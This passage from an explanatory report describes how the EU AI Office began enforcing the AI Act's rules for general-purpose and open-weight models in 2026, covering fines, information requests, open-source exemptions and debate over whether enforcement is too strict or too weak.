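The Commission could not punish breaches of these rules in their first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine firms up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For Meta, 3% would be about $7 billion at its recent rate of advertising sales.

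The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect a few days earlier, seems not to have changed the duties for general-purpose models or the open-source exemption. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). From 2 December 2026, it also bans AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, according to 高's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026). That ban addresses the best-documented harm from open image generators, though it will be easier to enforce against an app than against someone running a model at home.

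The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises developers, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, wouldn't name the recipients but said the Commission had asked some of them how they prevent theft of their models and monitor use after release. The Commission had also asked more than 30 companies about copyright, choosing those that hadn't published a training summary or had ignored informal questions.

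No public action has named an open-weight model. Some of those 30 companies probably publish weights, since the copyright questions concern the two duties that apply to every open developer. The only companies named so far are OpenAI and Anthropic, which the Commission has asked for more details about recent safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

The AI Office can download and test an open-weight model without the developer's help, which it can't do with a closed model such as Claude. But an order to withdraw a dangerous model would have little effect once the weights were published, as with the FRONTIER Act. The AI Office may also struggle to collect a fine from a Chinese developer with no European business, and under the exemption many foreign open-source developers don't need a representative in the EU.

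### Too strict or too weak?

Open-source groups mostly wanted lighter rules. While lawmakers were negotiating the Act in 2023, Hugging Face, GitHub, Creative Commons and others asked them to make the duties proportionate for open developers. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* welcomes the resulting exemptions but warns that they are "not blank cheques", because some duties remain and the exemptions don't cover models with systemic risk.

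For a volunteer project, even a copyright policy and a summary of training data take time. But people who want AI to be open have often asked for more information about training data, and the summary provides some. Volunteers are also unlikely to lose the exemption, which does not apply above 10^25 FLOP, because a training run that large costs many millions of dollars.

Safety groups are more worried about enforcement. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain urged EU leaders to follow the information requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. It also reports that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, said enforcement falls short of what he would like. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI Office's evaluation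 unit had 36 staff when the enforcement powers took effect.

CADE Project's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the Commission's AI Office expects its technical discussions with developers to intensify and will use its formal powers when cooperation fails. Starting with discussions is reasonable when a training summary is late, because the developer can publish it the following month. It is riskier for an open-weight model with dangerous abilities, because the discussions would have to finish before the release to make much difference.

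The letter's signatories also want the EU to check what developers report, including how much computation they used. The guidelines accept estimates with an error of up to 30%, so a developer could in good faith report 8 × 10^24 FLOP for a training run that had crossed the threshold. Outsiders can see how many parameters an open-weight model has, but often can't see how much text its developer trained it on. When a reported figure is that close to the threshold, the AI Office would learn more by testing the model than by arguing over the estimate.
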